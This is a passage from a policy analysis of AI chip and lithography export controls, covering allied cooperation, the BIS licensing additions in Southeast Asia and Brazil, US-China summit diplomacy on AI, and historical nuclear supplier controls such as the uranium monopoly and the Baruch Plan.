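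The allies also question whether Washington follows its own policy. Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that it made no sense for the United States to block European machines while some American firms could sell AI chips to China. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis as arguing that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that the United States now appears accommodating towards it. If Kilcrease is right that cooperation against Russia helped produce the 2023 deal, American diplomats have less goodwill to draw on this time.

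Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* opposes the bill on practical grounds. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new scanners. Like Triolo, the article predicts that lost sales will hurt foreign toolmakers and help their Chinese rivals. It cites a Bernstein estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese company might hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

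The market-share figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers all chipmaking tools. Tom's Hardware reports that China has no domestic equivalent of the immersion scanner for volume production. A Chinese factory may be able to replace an American etching machine this year and still have no replacement for a Dutch scanner, so the ban would probably slow advanced production for some years, until Chinese lithography caught up. The point about ordinary chips is stronger, because a ban covering the whole country, while making it harder for SMIC to evade the rules through another factory, also affects factories that make nothing for AI.

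An announced deadline also gives Chinese companies time to buy more scanners, as the delay in 2023 did. Unless the Dutch government refused licences in the meantime, China would receive 59 more immersion scanners during the full 240 days at its recent rate of about 90 a year, adding about a sixth to the estimated 340. A quiet agreement with the Netherlands that took effect on the day it was announced would avoid this, but a law that depends on a public threat makes such an agreement harder to reach.

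### Pax Silica

The US State Department also launched a supply group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to strengthen cooperation among friendly countries on everything AI hardware requires, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed the founding declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign then. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February.

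The Pax Silica declaration expresses intentions and does not oblige members to refuse any sale to China, so Pax Silica cannot close the servicing gap. It could make controls easier for allies to accept, for example if members helped replace the rare earths China might withhold in retaliation or the customers a toolmaker lost in China. But new mines and factories take years to build, while under the MATCH Act the United States would ask the Dutch government to give up sales within eight months.

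Membership also gives limited protection from American controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

### The countries added in November 2026

BIS already required licences for advanced chip exports to about 40 countries when it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). None of the five makes anything comparable to ASML's scanners, so they have much less to bargain with than the Netherlands. Their governments have mostly complied while asking for better terms.

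Malaysia has the most to lose. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that he was seeking clarification from Washington and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once he had official word of the requirements. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply". In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the bank CIMB estimates that the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in the worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. That is a modest loss in return for keeping access to American chips, since Malaysia's economy is growing at about 5 per cent a year.

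Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many controlled chips they import. This would help with an arms control agreement as well as with American enforcement, because a government other than the United States would hold the records. The records would not have to include chips outside US export controls, so they could omit Chinese chips. The electricity figures might still reveal a large undeclared cluster.

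The Malaysian ministry currently has no details of data centres' Chinese customers. In the Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the analyst Royce Tan explains that operators never had to report these details and that most have signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators only rent out buildings and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. BIS can demand this information from operators by threatening their chip supply, but it needs Malaysian officials to check whether the answers are true.

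Singapore's experience shows that such cooperation can go badly. Singapore began investigating the cloud company Megaspeed in February 2025. According to minister Josephine Teo, quoted in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the authorities learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. They later asked for help with declarations about the movement of servers, and got very little information from Supermicro, the American company they believed was involved in the transactions. Teo would not speculate about why American agencies might withhold information. In November 2026, BIS restricted exports to Singapore because of the risk of diversion.

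Singapore's ministries responded mildly. According to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, they said they were studying the measure and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for local companies. They also said they did not condone firms that used Singapore to break other countries' laws.

In Brazil the main complaint is about competition. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into the country without a licence because they are American, while a Brazilian cloud company has to apply for each transaction. ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian technology companies, says this could create unequal conditions between firms that compete for the same customers. BIS exempts the American companies for a security reason, since American parent companies are easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them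 a commercial advantage.

Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) says the United States listed Brazil because its data centres are growing fast and Huawei runs cloud services there. Washington does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. The Brazilian government set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule is a licensing requirement, not a ban. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that officials have not ruled out negotiating or contesting the rule, but were not very worried and recognised how much control the United States has over the chip supply.

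American licensing requirements could push countries like Brazil towards Huawei, whose presence was one of the reasons for the restriction. That risk is small while Huawei cannot fill its orders at home, but it would grow if Chinese production expanded and BIS processed applications slowly. BIS can also use licensing to encourage cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it works with American enforcers. A government that improves its controls can therefore expect easier access.

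### Acting alone, with a few allies or with rivals

A unilateral control comes from one state, a plurilateral one from a small group of like-minded states, and a multilateral one from a wide group that includes rivals. The table gives a judgement and a case for each.

| | Unilateral | Plurilateral | Multilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast: BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on the 19th | Slower: Japan and the Netherlands took four and six months to enforce what they announced in March 2023 | Very slow: adding an item to Wassenaar's lists can take three years |
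| Coverage | Good where American firms dominate: the remote-access rule applies to data centres worldwide | Good for key machines, with gaps: the 2023 deal left out servicing | Many states but few agreed goods: Wassenaar's lists did not cover the AI chips restricted in 2022 |
| Cost to the controlling state | High if foreign firms can step in: American toolmakers lost service work that ASML may still do | Shared, but allies want something back: BIS exempted them from its December 2024 rule | Few lost sales to other members, but little freedom: Wassenaar rules out a control aimed at China |
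| Legitimacy | Low abroad: the Dutch foreign ministry calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" | Higher among allies: the Dutch government used its own law in 2023 | Highest: even Russia has agreed to Wassenaar's lists |
| Ease of reversal | Easy for an agency: BIS published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and abandoned it in May | Harder: Dutch licensing rules stay in force if BIS drops its own | Hardest: Wassenaar members would need consensus to remove an item |

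The United States can accept the drawbacks of controlling AI chips alone, because its companies dominate the market and acting quickly prevents stockpiling. If it controlled lithography without Dutch cooperation, it would depend on ASML's fear of losing its American suppliers and customers. That fear might well be enough to make ASML obey, but the control would also give ASML a reason to replace American parts, and the Dutch government a reason to withhold help when BIS wanted to trace a machine or question an engineer.

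Washington can easily reverse its export controls, which gives it something to trade with China but causes trouble with allies. The Dutch government has to worry that Washington will relax its own rules in a trade deal, as it did with the H200, after the Dutch have made ASML give up Chinese customers. The MATCH Act would partly address that worry because, as ChinaTalk points out, no future president could undo the equipment controls alone once they were in law. But American negotiators would then need the agreement of Congress as well as the Dutch government before offering China any scanners.

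China would have to take part in any chip controls meant to enforce a mutual limit on AI, but it does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. A new body could give China a say over the rules and inspections. But if that body required consensus, as Wassenaar does, either China or the United States could keep every new chip off the control list, and the list would be out of date within one or two generations of Nvidia's products.

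## Whether chip controls help or hinder talks with China

Before China could join a common body that governs chips, it would have to reach some agreement with the United States on AI. American chip controls could help, hinder, or have little effect on the chances of such an agreement. If the controls give Washington leverage, we would expect China to make concessions on AI after the United States tightens them, or in return for an offer to ease them. If they hinder talks, we would expect meetings to stall or China to retaliate after each tightening. If chip controls and AI diplomacy are largely independent, a change in one should have little effect on the other.

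The United States both tightened and eased its controls between 2024 and 2026, which allows a rough test of how they affect talks with China. An especially useful case is BIS's remote-access rule, released on 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen.

### How Washington traded an export control for rare earths

Early evidence suggests that controls hinder talks. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, China tied progress to the removal of chip controls, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). That December, after the Biden administration widened the controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

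A larger exchange followed in 2025. In September BIS issued its affiliates rule, which would extend the restrictions on listed firms to foreign companies they own. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the threshold is 50 per cent and that BIS would add stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another. On 9 October, less than three weeks after BIS issued the rule, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. The timing suggests that China was responding to the rule, although the two governments were also fighting over tariffs.

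Trump and Xi settled the dispute on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October controls worldwide, and the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year. The United States also cut a tariff by ten percentage points, and China promised to buy soybeans, restrict the ingredients of fentanyl and end its investigations of American chip companies.

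Trump and Xi hardly discussed AI at their meeting. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that Xi named it as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate. Some had speculated that Trump would allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Trump and Xi had not specifically discussed them.

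The Busan deal shows that Washington can trade an export control for something it wants. But both governments mainly gave up measures they had announced in the previous six weeks, so the deal left them roughly where they had been that summer. The White House said China would also issue general licences that amounted to removing all its mineral controls since 2023. That looks optimistic, because Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) put Chinese rare-earth exports in May 2026 at about half their level before the restrictions, and China promised again that month to deal with American shortages.

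The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 to match a two-month extension of the truce. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that BIS has not repealed the rule. Its text remains in the regulations and is set to take effect when the suspension ends.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

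Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five months after he agreed to let China buy the H200. If easing the controls made China more willing to cooperate on AI, some sign of that should have appeared during the visit.

The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists two new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, but does not mention AI or chips. Tech Times reports that no document was signed on a proposed AI governance framework. A more positive commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

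The two leaders also endorsed "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima describes Trump's aim as opening China's market to American business. Xi wanted a predictable relationship in which Washington did not obstruct China's rise. A new chip control would breach the spirit of the agreement as Xi understood it, even if nobody had mentioned chips.

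The Washington summit in September produced more on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, that would meet by November to discuss risks and benefits. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry included the AI dialogue in its own list of eight results. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

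Neither side's summary mentioned export controls. Greer said the American negotiators had taken all national security controls "off the table" in the trade talks. He also attended the AI talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York the previous Sunday, and said nobody had raised the controls there either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the silence strange, since Xi had regularly brought up the controls with Biden. Chan attributes the change to China's growing confidence in its own chip industry.

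In Geneva, China made the removal of controls a condition, but in Washington it agreed to a dialogue with most of them still in force. Chan's explanation would account for that change. But if China minds the controls less because it needs American chips less, it will also offer American negotiators less to have them lifted.

Greer's remarks are good evidence that chips were not on the formal agenda, but they don't rule out a private conversation. Paul Triolo, who wants narrower controls, told the newspaper that neither government would admit to progress on chips because powerful groups in both countries oppose any concession. He thought Beijing had probably sought assurances against new controls.

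### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Despite the remote-access rule, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead as planned on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on the military use of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

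These statements differ in scope. If a general ordered an attack and an AI-guided drone then chose its own targets, the operation would satisfy the narrower version because a person launched it. But it would break a rule that a person must take part in every military decision. Bessent did not say which version Xi had accepted.

China described the conversation differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This proposal is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. At the White House in September, Xi had already called for keeping AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so the November rule can't have produced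 that position.

On 20 November, Trump gave yet another description, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because AI might be "too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He had rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI earlier that week, in an APEC speech quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

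The Shenzhen understanding is therefore best treated as an American official's account of a conversation, which the Chinese summary partly supports. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is broader but much vaguer than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

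The incident channel was not working by the time of the summit either, according to several people familiar with the discussions cited in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a machine-assisted rewrite of news reports. Officials were still relying on direct contact. Bessent and He were due to discuss the channel in Shenzhen, along with standards for testing advanced models, but WGCU describes the trip's results as mostly agreements to keep talking.

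CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary mentioned AI chips. The Chinese side did publish Xi's views on Taiwan and trade, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Xi also said the two countries should stop unresolved disagreements from escalating. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets this as a veiled reference to the new controls. The White House had not published its own summary when these reports appeared.

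### China's response to the November rule

Beijing had objected to the rule before the summit. On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States "insists on going its own way" and asked it to return to consultation.

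Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the leaders. In the American account of the Busan deal, the US promised to suspend the affiliates rule but not to stop issuing chip controls. But Triolo says Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the deal. The two governments may have left Busan with different ideas of what they had agreed. If so, China could retaliate against any later control.

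Within days, China had an easy opportunity to retaliate. It had suspended its ban on mineral exports to the United States only until 27 November, and could have let the suspension lapse. Instead, the commerce ministry extended it on 24 November. The Straits Times reports that the extension brought the suspension into line with the rest of the truce, which expires on 10 January. An airline owned by China Southern then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

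This suggests that tightening controls does not always provoke retaliation, particularly since China responded in less than three weeks in 2025. But China had not accepted the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and might still act. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China kept a "re-escalation switch" in case the next chip control went further.

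China also had reasons to wait that had little to do with the rule. Trump had just helped bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia, which Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called "a huge victory" for China. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and would prefer stable relations until then. He was also due to see Trump again in December, at a Florida summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

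Waiting also makes sense because of the timing. The truce expires on 10 January, but data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February to get licences. China will therefore have to decide on renewal 38 days before it can see how strictly BIS enforces the rule against those data centres.

### Why minerals give China leverage

China's power over minerals resembles American power over chips. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. China was also the leading producer of germanium metal.

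Gallium goes into radar and power electronics, and germanium into infrared lenses and optical fibre. Refiners mostly recover both as by-products of other metals, gallium from aluminium ore and germanium largely from zinc. A country that loses its supply therefore has to add recovery equipment at a suitable refinery rather than open a new mine, and the refinery's owner may not want to invest when China could resume cheap exports at any time. China has less power over antimony supply, because nearly two-thirds of mine output comes from other countries.

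A mineral ban also does harm sooner than a chip ban, because factories use up their gallium and magnets, while data centres keep the processors they already have. Stockpiles can reduce the harm, especially for metals that industry needs only in small quantities, but they have to be built up before the ban.

The Straits Times credits China's export controls on rare earths with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The United States bought about 70 per cent of its imported rare earths from China when Trump returned to office. Between January and April 2025 he signed several orders to speed up American mining, but similar efforts in 2020 and 2022 achieved little, according to Tech Times.

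China's leverage should decline as other countries build refineries, just as American leverage declines as China builds chip factories. Until then, each government can seriously harm the other, which discourages both from escalating. This may help explain why Washington kept the affiliates rule suspended in November and why Beijing kept its mineral ban suspended after the remote-access rule.

### What the record supports

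The table sets each American move, or period without one, beside what happened next.

| Date | American move on chips | Next step on AI | Next step on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls | None recorded | China banned exports of three minerals to the United States |
| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Xi suggested cooperation on AI, among other subjects | China restricted rare earths, then both sides suspended their measures |
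| December 2025 to January 2026 | Permission to sell H200s | No signed document on AI in May | Beijing limited its companies' purchases |
| September 2026 | No major change | Dialogue and incident channel agreed | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Talk of human control and joint guardrails | China threatened countermeasures, then extended its pause on the mineral ban |

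The trade column gives some support to the view that tightening causes retaliation, since China restricted minerals after two of the three times the US tightened controls. The AI column shows no such pattern. The leaders still discussed an AI agreement despite the remote-access rule, and the H200 decision did not produce one. The most concrete progress came in September, when American chip policy was hardly changing.

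A simpler explanation for the September progress is that both governments fear AI itself. Veja reports that both worry about AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that AI agents had recently broken into government websites. A channel for reporting such incidents would help both countries whatever they thought about chips.

The evidence so far suggests that the separate-tracks view fits AI diplomacy best, while chip controls remain tied to trade. But five episodes can't establish much, and other events influenced all of them. Tariffs, aircraft orders and farm sales were part of the same negotiations. Democrats won both chambers of Congress two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, and Huang's resignation gave supporters of tighter controls an opening. If Xi had cancelled the meeting, it would have been hard to tell whether he was reacting to the rule,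 to the scandal or to Trump's weaker position at home.

The American agencies also disagreed. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Bessent had pushed for tougher action for months, but that other advisers and Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a less restrictive policy. His department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Trump told reporters that neither view was wrong.

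A threat works best when the other side knows how to end it. Chinese observers had reason to think that no Chinese offer on AI would end US chip controls. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, called the rule hasty and blamed domestic pressure and struggles between departments. A government that believes this will try to strengthen its friends in Washington, or appeal directly to the president, before it considers a concession. Beijing's actions in November fit this pattern fairly well.

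More basically, chip controls are unlikely to stay separate from arms control talks because a cap on computing power would limit chips directly. The two governments' agreements on AI so far require little of either side. They have agreed to a dialogue and made a general promise of human control, which limits neither country until it is defined. To negotiate a cap, they would have to discuss how many processors each country may hold, and Chinese negotiators could hardly do that without discussing the rules that stop them from buying processors.

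The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the rule might overshadow the summit. Triolo expects China to retaliate strongly if Congress passes new limits on chipmaking equipment, with wider controls on rare earths and the machines that process them. If the AI dialogue continued despite that, the case for separate tracks would be much stronger. If China suspended the dialogue too, it would seem more likely that China stayed calm in November because it was waiting to respond.

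### Why a control must be removable to be a bargaining chip

China gains something by making a concession only if the concession changes what Washington does. The gain can be written as

G = (q₀ − q₁) × H

where H is the harm that a control does to China, q₀ is the chance that China faces the control if it refuses a deal, and q₁ is the chance that it faces the control if it accepts. Suppose a control would cost China $10 billion, with a 90 per cent chance that Washington keeps it after a refusal and a 30 per cent chance that it keeps it after a deal. Accepting is then worth (0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = $6 billion to China, and Beijing should consider any limit on AI that costs it less than that.

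If Washington would keep the control whatever China did, the chance of it staying in place would be 90 per cent with or without a deal, and China would gain nothing by agreeing. China would also gain nothing if Washington meant to lift the control anyway and the chance was 30 per cent in both cases. Even a severe control may therefore give Washington no leverage, and an administration eager to sell chips can lose its leverage as easily as one that refuses ever to sell them.

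American policy in late 2026 was mixed. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls were not up for negotiation. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. But he had also told Fox News, according to CNA, that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Such sales would depend on the age of the chips and would not require China to agree to anything.

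Officials may call a control non-negotiable to get more in return for lifting it. Beijing has little reason to take such statements literally after Washington reversed its restrictions on H20 chips and chip-design software. But those reversals resulted from commercial lobbying and trade talks. If China can get controls relaxed by suspending its restrictions on mineral exports or buying aircraft, it has no need to offer limits on AI, which would be a larger concession.

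The officials also have a respectable argument for refusing to bargain. The government justifies chip controls as a national security measure, and selling China more soybeans would not reduce any danger from its having the chips. Trading the controls for farm sales would also confirm the Chinese claim that security was a pretext. Daniel Remler of CNAS thinks Bessent wants to work with Beijing on AI risks but will not give up measures he considers necessary for security.

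This argument is weaker when the concession concerns AI. If China accepted a verified limit on large training runs, selling it chips would be less dangerous because it could do less with them. An American president could then relax a control without abandoning its purpose. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* notes that Trump instead asked for a share of the revenue in exchange for better chips.

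China would also have to believe that Washington could keep its word. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to keep his promises after the midterm elections. The bills attached to the defence package would take some decisions away from him.

The affiliates rule suggests a workable way to trade chip controls for AI limits. BIS suspended the rule for a fixed period without repealing it, so it returns unless someone acts. China has done the same with its mineral ban. An AI agreement could suspend a chip control for a year at a time, with renewal depending on an inspectors' report. China would get something it wanted, and Washington could respond to cheating by letting the suspension lapse, without a new law or rule. The renewal date would have to differ from those of the trade truce, because all the present suspensions end on 10 January 2027 and an AI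 limit that expired with them could collapse in a quarrel over tariffs.

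## What nuclear and Cold War supplier controls show

The United States has tied exports to inspections before. Since 1978, American law has required most countries that buy American reactors and nuclear fuel to open all their civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors. The United States has also used harsher supply controls. In the 1940s it cut Britain off from nuclear information and tried to control the world's uranium supply, and from 1950 to 1994 it and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. For much of this time, governments were negotiating over arms or already bound by treaties. The four cases therefore offer some evidence on whether supply control slows its target, how it affects the chances of agreement, and whether it lasts once other suppliers appear.

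### Cornering the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, wanted plenty of uranium for it and as little as possible for anyone else. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Groves's staff gathered information on more than fifty countries, and how tens of millions of dollars passed through his personal bank account to avoid scrutiny by Congress. In 1945 Belgium granted exclusive rights to the ore from its Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union.

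That December, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told Secretary of War Robert Patterson that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of existing producers but had less control over undeveloped deposits. Sweden had 40 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits suitable for early development. Other large deposits were so poor that they might be worth developing in ten years or more, and only if cost did not matter. The Trust controlled 35 per cent of those, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore unless it completely disregarded the cost.

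Stalin did disregard the cost. The Soviet Union started with very little uranium, as Mellor recounts in *Soviet uranium boosters* (2021). In spring 1945 the secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore. If all of it had been as rich as the best ore from Tiuia-Muiun, an old Central Asian mine (4.52 per cent uranium oxide), it would have contained about 19 tons of the oxide. Groves considered 100 tons of uranium and thorium the smallest workable stock for an atomic project.

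The secret police put prisoners to work in the mines, but the uranium shortage eased mainly because the Soviet Union gained control of rich deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany after the war. By 1948 it had enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment, and it tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the monopoly "significantly hampered" the Soviet project, but the delay after 1945 may have been short. Stalin launched his crash programme that August and had a bomb four years later. According to Gordin, no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. By that standard, unlimited ore would have saved Stalin about six months. The delay could have been longer, because Soviet spies had obtained much of the American research and the lack of ore had already held back Soviet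 work during the war.

American officials expected a much longer delay. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. An October 1946 intelligence estimate, quoted in a CIA history, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and analysts hardly changed that estimate before the Soviet test.

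Unlike most other forecasters, Groves knew about the uranium monopoly, and this probably made him overconfident. He was right that ore and industry would be the main obstacles, but he underestimated what Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them. Estimates of how long today's chokepoints will last can be wrong in the same way if they are based only on how hard a machine is to copy and not on how much Beijing will spend to copy it.

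### The Baruch Plan

While the Trust was secretly buying up uranium, American officials were drafting a plan for international ownership of the metal. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent countries from building bombs. It therefore proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The authority would spread those plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

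President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who presented his own version in June. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department, identifies one major change, which was to add fixed penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) identifies other changes: Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step.

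That first step would have required the Soviet Union to reveal how much uranium it had, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage and could still withdraw. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at once. An AI agreement that began with an inventory of China's chip factories would be similarly one-sided unless the United States disclosed something equally valuable at the same time.

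The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite bias. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months, when only the United States had any. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption.

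Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", so it can't be blamed on the American monopoly alone. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov did call the plan a device for preserving that monopoly, and Stalin learned something of the Trust's work through Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent in the British embassy in Washington. But the two governments also distrusted each other, many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a threat to Moscow. Stalin had also begun his own bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given that programme up.

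The monopoly did not give Washington much leverage either. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but turned to international control after finding that it did not. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on "denaturing", or treating reactor fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. Groves and some scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it never worked as its supporters hoped. Designers of an AI chip agreement could make the same mistake if they relied on security hardware that nobody has yet built.

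A November 1948 draft directive for Soviet negotiators described a quota on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons themselves. Such a quota would have left the existing American bombs in place. China could make the same objection to a limit on new AI chips that let each country keep the chips it already had.

### Cutting off Britain

Britain started the first serious bomb programme, then merged it into the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep working together after the war, but they kept the agreement secret from most officials. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman ignored it when he found out. In August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Congress was mainly concerned with whether civilians or soldiers would run the American programme, and few members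 knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain.

Britain had restarted its own bomb project after Hiroshima, a year before the act, so the act did not create its ambition to build a bomb. But it removed the main alternative to a national project. When ministers hesitated over the cost in October 1946, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin insisted on a British bomb with a Union Jack on it. A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

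Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after Hiroshima, three years later than the Soviet Union, although it had its own Manhattan Project veterans and a share in the Combined Development Trust's uranium. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 probably delayed Britain somewhat, since British scientists had to repeat work that Americans had already done. But the comparison suggests that a government's willingness to spend matters more than how strictly others try to deny it supplies.

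The United States also still needed uranium from the partner it had cut off. Britain was entitled to part of the Congo's output, and American planners wanted all of it. In January 1948, Britain gave up its share for two years, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, it received only limited technical information.

Full cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs. Congress amended the law, and the two governments agreed to share weapon designs. The embargo ended when Britain had shown that it could manage without American help, and Washington got no limit on British weapons in return. If the United States restricts today's allies along with its rivals, they may similarly conclude that a country with its own supply gets better terms.

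### How the full-safeguards rule spread

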